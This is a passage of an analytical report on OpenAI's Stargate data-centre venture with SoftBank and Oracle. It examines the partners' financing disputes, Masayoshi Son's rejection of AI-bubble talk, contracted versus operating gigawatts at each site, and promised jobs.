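In February 2026, Anissa Gardizy published the fullest account of the dispute in The Information, *Inside OpenAI's Scramble to Get Computing Power After Stargate Stalled*. According to The Decoder's summary, *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, the joint venture had hired nobody and was not developing any data centres more than a year after the launch. Gardizy's sources, three people involved in what her report called a "shelved idea", described disagreements over who would be responsible for what and how to structure the collaboration.

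OpenAI then tried to build its own data centres but could not get the financing, because lenders did not want to back projects costing billions for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. The Financial Times had reported in January 2025, citing sources, that OpenAI would be the only user of Stargate's data centres. This helps to explain the lenders' caution, since repayment would depend on rent from OpenAI alone.

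The separate doubts about Stargate are connected in this case. The lenders had money but withheld it because they doubted that the spending would earn a return, which left OpenAI short of funds.

OpenAI went back to its partners and negotiated with each separately. Sherwood News reported that Oracle borrows the money and leases the capacity to OpenAI, and that the two companies share any cost overruns or savings. OpenAI and SoftBank argued over who would control a site in Milam County, Texas. They settled the dispute in a marathon session at SoftBank's Tokyo headquarters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*. SoftBank's subsidiary would develop and own the site, while OpenAI would control the design and sign a long lease. OpenAI (2026) had announced a 1.2-gigawatt lease with SB Energy that January.

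The articles in The Decoder, Sherwood News and Tom's Hardware all rely on Gardizy's report, so they count as one account, but they disagree about who objected. The Decoder and Sherwood News wrote that lenders had refused OpenAI, whereas Tom's Hardware wrote that OpenAI's investors had balked at the cost. The difference matters because lenders who refuse are worried about being repaid, while investors who object may just want OpenAI to spend its money on something else. Two of the three articles name lenders, which also fits the outcome better, since Oracle ended up doing the borrowing.

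All three companies declined to comment on the report. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had given a more flattering explanation in Davos, saying that OpenAI was deliberately working with partners to protect its balance sheet. Both accounts may be true, since a company that lenders turn down can still decide that renting suits it better. But OpenAI was hoping to raise $100 billion from investors at the time, so Friar had an incentive to present renting as a choice. OpenAI later described Stargate as an umbrella term and said that it preferred to lease computing power, according to Jowi Morales of Tom's Hardware. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters* reported that Keith Heyde, who had championed OpenAI's plan to build its own data centers, had left the company.

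The venture as Son described it at the White House very likely never functioned, though the partners did work together in pairs. Gardizy's three sources may have held grudges, and people who watch a project fail tend to blame one another's employers. But insiders would know whether a company had staff, and the partners could easily have corrected the report if it was wrong. The report also agrees with what Catz and Goto had said openly the year before, and SoftBank's accounts show no visible payment to a Stargate company.

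### "Blasphemy against AI"

Even a venture with full funding and friendly partners could fail to make money. An investment boom is a bubble if investors pay far more for assets than the assets will ever earn, and by 2026 Son was asked at almost every public appearance whether AI was one. "I think it's blasphemy against AI if you say it's a bubble," he said at SoftBank's shareholder meeting in June, according to Reuters, as cited in Tangermann (2026), *Softbank CEO Who’s Invested $64 Billion in OpenAI Says It’s “Blasphemy*. Stanciuc (2026), *SoftBank’s Son says calling AI a bubble is ‘an insult’*, reports that he called such talk an insult to AI at the same meeting, and describes "blasphemy" as an earlier remark. The two words may be translations of one Japanese remark. Son had also said that people who talk of a bubble are "not smart enough, period".

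These are insults rather than arguments. Son had made an argument earlier in June, when he told CNBC that the AI revolution was "more than 10x, probably 50x bigger" than the dot-com boom. He accepted that "some correction" might come, but said that electronics and motor manufacturing had crashed in 1929 and then grown for the next hundred years, so a crash would be his best opportunity to invest.

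Son's comparison supports the view that AI will matter enormously, which many people who fear a bubble also believe, but it does not show that investors who buy at today's prices will get their money back. Someone who bought shares with borrowed money in 1929 could have lost everything long before the recovery, and SoftBank has borrowed heavily. In July Son said that AI would need $5 trillion a year by 2040, without explaining how he had calculated it. If he is right, the industry will have to earn far more to justify the spending, which gives investors more reason to worry.

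Son knows SoftBank's investments better than any outsider, but he has more to lose than almost anyone if investors decide that AI is a bubble. According to Tangermann, Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that SoftBank insiders were worried about his committing more than $60 billion to OpenAI and thought he was star-struck by Altman. They spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't tell how many there were or how senior they were.

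That autumn, the correction Son had allowed for seemed to be starting. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on 14 September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of AI. By 10 November they were down more than half from their June peak, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). They dropped 14.48% on 20 November, the largest one-day fall since August 2024, according to 东方财富网's *AI投资担忧升温 软银暴跌14.48% 创2024年8月以来最大单日跌幅* (2026). Five days later they reached their lowest level since July 2025, after falls in Arm's shares and Anthropic's shaky stock-market debut, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year* (2026).

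Son had said he would treat a correction as an opportunity. When one came, Goto said it was not the time to invest aggressively, citing the fall in share prices and the rising cost of credit. SoftBank's earlier overspending was part of the trouble. The Wall Street Journal found that the company had reserved far more power-plant turbines than it could use. SoftBank had found the money and then lost much of it, which is nearly the opposite of what Musk alleged in January 2025.

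Share prices are poor evidence of whether data centres will be profitable. SoftBank's shares rose 92% in 2025, a year in which the venture completed no reported deals, and they sometimes rise and fall sharply within days. Kageyama (2026) reports in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* that the shares closed nearly 14% higher on 10 November, hours before the company announced its loss. Analysts at the bank Macquarie still expected long-term growth in AI to support SoftBank.

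OpenAI's revenue is better evidence, because OpenAI must pay for its data centres from what it earns or can raise. SoftBank's shares were up 15% on the morning of 4 December, their biggest gain since May, according to 每日经济新闻's *软银集团股价上涨15%，为自5月21日以来的最大涨幅* (2026). They fell sharply later that day on reports of weak revenue targets at OpenAI, according to Schlegel's *OpenAI-Schock* (2026).

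## What has been contracted and built

The launch statement and the White House speeches gave Stargate's size only in dollars, not in gigawatts (GW), the unit of power developers usually use to measure large data centres. Yet OpenAI wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that when it announced Stargate, "we committed to securing 10GW of AI infrastructure" by 2029.

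The 10 GW figure was in use by 23 September 2025, when OpenAI (2025) issued a joint release with Oracle and SoftBank that mentioned "the full $500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment we announced in January". The partners may have had 10 GW in mind all along, but they added it to the public promise after the launch. It is easier to meet than their original intention to invest $500 billion, because OpenAI can "secure" 10 GW just by signing for it, and other companies can own the buildings, buy the chips and borrow the money.

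### Ten gigawatts under contract

The September release announced five new sites: Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio, and a Midwestern site later identified as being in Wisconsin. Together with Abilene and CoreWeave's projects, they brought planned capacity to nearly 7 GW and planned investment to over $400 billion in three years. Much of this came from a July 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Oracle to develop up to 4.5 GW, worth more than $300 billion over five years. In October, a site in Saline Township, Michigan, raised the planned totals to over 8 GW and $450 billion, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025).

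The partners said in September that they were on a clear path to securing all 10 GW by the end of 2025. They probably missed that date by a few months, though OpenAI still passed 10 GW well before 2029. It announced on 29 April 2026 that it had done so, having added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. It therefore had less than 10 GW at the end of January, unless the April total was above 13 GW, which OpenAI did not claim.

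OpenAI had signed for this capacity, but most of it had not yet been built. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead* describes the 3 GW as contracted and attributes 2 GW of it to Amazon. Neither Amazon nor CoreWeave was a founding investor in the venture. The 10 GW is therefore the total American computing power OpenAI has arranged for itself, whether or not SoftBank is involved.

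### Abilene from above

The best independent evidence of what has been built comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Its researchers measure the chillers and cooling towers visible in satellite and aerial images. Because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, the size of the cooling system indicates how much power a site can draw. The researchers then check this estimate against permits and company disclosures, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains.

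Epoch AI distinguishes IT power, which runs the computing equipment, from total power, which also covers cooling and lighting and is typically about 1.3 times as large. Companies often don't specify which they mean, so two correct figures for one site can differ by a third or more.

Abilene is the only one of the seven American Stargate sites that Epoch AI has found in operation. The developer Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. SoftBank has no known role there. Workers had begun clearing the land by 31 May 2024, five months before the election, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The campus has eight buildings, fewer than the ten Ellison had said were being built.

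The first building at Abilene was running by late September 2025 and the second by the end of that year. On 10 September 2026, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts (MW) of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up by 1 November, bringing the site to 824 MW and making it the third-largest known AI data centre in the world.

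The 824 MW figure is less certain than the 618 MW figure. In the latest satellite images, from July, the last two buildings had roofs, but workers were still fitting them out. Epoch AI based the November date on a comparison with Building 3. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and Building 3 had needed about seven more months from that point. But Epoch AI now dates Building 3's start to late May, which makes the gap eight months and would put Building 8's start in late November.

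Epoch AI has also overestimated how much of Abilene was operating before. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed four buildings as operating, with 0.6 GW of total power. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was running, and Epoch AI's timeline now shows only two buildings operating on that date. Images can show that a building looks finished, but not whether its chips are running.

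Even so, Abilene is a real achievement. OpenAI has already used the site to train GPT-5.5, its most capable model as of April 2026.

### The sites still under construction

None of the other six sites had computing power online when Epoch AI last assessed them, between April and July 2026. Most should be finished around the end of 2028, weeks before Son's four years are up.

The largest of these sites is in New Mexico, where Epoch AI projects 1,750 MW of IT power at a cost of $66.3 billion. Images from June showed structural work on the main buildings but no completed roofs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. In Michigan, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* projects 988 MW for $37.4 billion. The Wisconsin site, at Port Washington, should draw 1.3 GW of total power, and construction there had reached the foundations by February.

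Construction in Shackelford County is further along. The developer, Vantage, is constructing ten buildings with a combined 1,400 MW of IT power, at a projected cost of $53 billion. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, the first should start operating in August 2027 and the last in November 2028.

The campus also needs its own power plant. On 19 November 2026, Texas gave the power company VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines there, with a capacity of 2,582 MW. Michael Thomas of Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, reported the permit in *Texas Clears the Way* (2026). VoltaGrid's earlier permit, for 709 MW, covered less than half of what the campus needs. The new one exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 GW for the whole site, so it removes a serious legal obstacle to finishing the campus, but VoltaGrid still has to install the engines.

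Power equipment is one reason these projects are hard to speed up. Crusoe bought turbines of a type designed for aircraft because the usual kind would have taken seven years to arrive. Other developers turned to engines and fuel cells. In June, Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found Stargate slower and more expensive than competitors' projects.

### SoftBank's two sites

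SoftBank took on two of the five sites announced in September 2025, Milam County and Lordstown. The partners said these could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by March 2027, but the sites will almost certainly fall far short of that.

At Milam, the SoftBank subsidiary SB Energy is building a 1.2 GW campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* found no power online in July 2026. The first building was due to be completed on 15 October, according to Data Center Map's *Stargate Milam County*. Epoch AI allows six months between completion and full operation at Shackelford, and the same delay would bring Milam's first building into full operation in April 2027. In its April report, Epoch AI did not expect the whole campus until late 2028.

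Based on announcements from 2025, Epoch AI lists SoftBank as the owner of Milam's chips. It puts the site's total cost at $32.5 billion. If SoftBank does buy the chips, it will be contributing to Stargate much more directly than by holding OpenAI shares. But the site's total cost exceeds all the purchase commitments in SoftBank's March 2026 accounts, excluding OpenAI shares, so SoftBank had probably not ordered most of the chips by then. It did invest $500 million in SB Energy in January 2026, matching OpenAI's investment.

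The Lordstown site is mainly a factory where SoftBank and the manufacturer Foxconn make servers and data-centre equipment. In September 2025 the partners said that SoftBank had broken ground on a data centre there and would have it running in 2026. In April 2026, Epoch AI could see some cleared land but no large-scale construction. It expects no more than 0.3 GW from the site, and the village has since banned future data centres.

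### The Ohio lease

SoftBank's contracted role in Stargate grew greatly on 17 August 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease on the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus around a former uranium plant.

According to the original announcements, OpenAI leased about 8 GW of IT power at the Ohio campus, and SB Energy (2026) said that it and SoftBank would build at least 10 GW of generation to supply it. News reports gave the campus different sizes. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) used the 10 GW figure, while the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI and Nvidia join forces for new enormous Ohio data center* incorrectly described at least 8 GW of total electrical power, when the 8 GW covers only the computing equipment.

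The campus would be nearly ten times the size of Abilene, but very little of it will be ready within Son's four years. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, mostly from the existing grid, and the rest by 2032. Further capacity will need new infrastructure, and SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on power plants and $4.2 billion on transmission lines. The project also depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

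Construction of the data center campus may not start on the federal land that the partners advertised. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, found that SB Energy's permit applications cover a little over 1,000 acres of nearby private property, where the company planned to begin construction in October. The company had already held a groundbreaking ceremony in March.

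OpenAI will pay rent only as SB Energy completes each part, so SB Energy has to raise the construction money first, with a tenant that lenders had already turned down. Nvidia's guarantee addresses this by supporting the credit for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 GW of IT power, with an option on the other 3.75 GW. Deutscher, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Nvidia would cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandoned the lease and nobody else took it. If SB Energy then had to sell the site, Nvidia would make up the difference in value, up to $105 billion.

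That is the most Nvidia could lose, and it may never pay any of it. Its backing reflects its own interests as well as any confidence in OpenAI, because the campus will use only Nvidia's chips. The backing still makes the lease more credible, since Nvidia now also stands to lose a great deal if the first half fails. According to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, Nvidia had reduced its initial commitment to that first phase.

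### From pledge to power

The table shows capacity as of early December 2026, in total power where the sources allow. The figures overlap because a site under construction is usually also under contract.

| Stage | Capacity | Dollars | SoftBank's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledged | No figure at the launch; 10 GW in later statements | $500 billion | Never stated |
| Contracted | Over 10 GW by April 2026 (OpenAI, which did not specify IT or total power), plus about 10 GW in Ohio | No overall total; over $300 billion for Oracle's 4.5 GW | About 11 GW: Ohio and Milam |
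| Under construction | About 8 GW at five sites, plus up to 0.3 GW at Lordstown (Epoch AI) | About $189 billion when finished, for four of the sites | Milam, 1.2 GW and $32.5 billion; Lordstown |
| Operating | 0.9 GW delivered, according to Oracle; 1.2 GW by Epoch AI's estimate | $23.4 billion to $31.2 billion | None |

The bottom row covers only Stargate's own sites. OpenAI also uses computing power from CoreWeave and other cloud companies, and some of that contracted capacity may already be running. The dollar figures in that row are also lower than actual spending, because Epoch AI adds a building's cost only when the building starts operating, and developers have already spent money on unfinished ones.

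With those allowances, about a tenth of the 10 GW is operating after nearly half of the four years. The share is low partly because large data centres take years to build, so the partners always had to finish most of the capacity near the end. But they now have hardly any room for delay.

Reaching 10 GW would not prove that anyone had invested $500 billion either. Epoch AI estimates about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power at each of five of the sites, so it evidently applies a standard rate. At that rate, 10 GW of IT power would cost $380 billion, and 10 GW of total power would cost less than $300 billion. The partners' figures from September 2025 work out at about $57 billion per gigawatt, perhaps because they include power plants or replacement chips.

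### Plans dropped and plans in doubt

OpenAI has abandoned some of the projects it announced. The September 2025 release counted a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene among the new capacity. OpenAI later decided against the expansion and said it would put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI paused a British project because of high energy costs and dropped one in Norway. Of the three, only the Abilene expansion counted towards an American target, and OpenAI's decision against it is a good reason to treat planned gigawatts as provisional.

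In the elections of 3 November 2026, candidates who wanted to restrict data centres won in Texas, Georgia and Ohio. The next day, OpenAI executives discussed whether to revise their expectations of computing capacity for 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). The Journal cited one unnamed person, and OpenAI has announced no cuts or delays.

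Two days after those discussions, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the expansion would go ahead, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026) reported. Both accounts could be right, because a company can keep all its projects and still expect some to be late. The day before Friar spoke, OpenAI had promised to pay its future campuses' energy costs in full and to stop asking public officials for non-disclosure agreements.

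Texas matters most for 2027, since the first buildings at Shackelford and Milam should start operating then. Governor Greg Abbott paused data-centre permits in September, and his administration resumed them in mid-November, after he lost to Gina Hinojosa. Hinojosa has promised a longer pause, according to *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026). But she has said she cannot stop data centres that already have permits, so VoltaGrid got its approval for Shackelford before her pause could block it.

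The Georgia project is at an earlier stage. OpenAI plans to spend $30 billion there, according to *OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a new mega 3.2 GW data* (Collins, 2026). The utility Georgia Power is due to supply the 3.2 GW of electricity in phases between 2028 and 2032, so the project could not help OpenAI in 2027.

### Jobs

The companies have published nothing that comes close to confirming the 100,000 immediate jobs Trump promised. OpenAI's April 2026 post describes Abilene in enough detail to compare the site's water use to that of four households, but it gives no number of workers, even though Abilene is the one place where OpenAI could report existing jobs.

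The other job figures are forecasts. In September 2025 the partners expected over 25,000 on-site jobs at Oracle's three new sites and the Abilene expansion, which OpenAI later dropped. OpenAI expects another 35,000 construction jobs in Pike County over six years. That makes over 60,000 in total, which could approach 100,000 with the remaining sites and supplier jobs. But many of these jobs will come years after the launch, and the construction jobs end when a site is finished.

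Far fewer people will work at the data centres permanently. OpenAI expects 2,500 long-term operating jobs in Pike County, or about 310 per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, 10 GW would employ roughly 3,100 people. Smaller campuses may need more staff per gigawatt, but reaching 100,000 jobs would require over thirty times as many per gigawatt as in Pike County.
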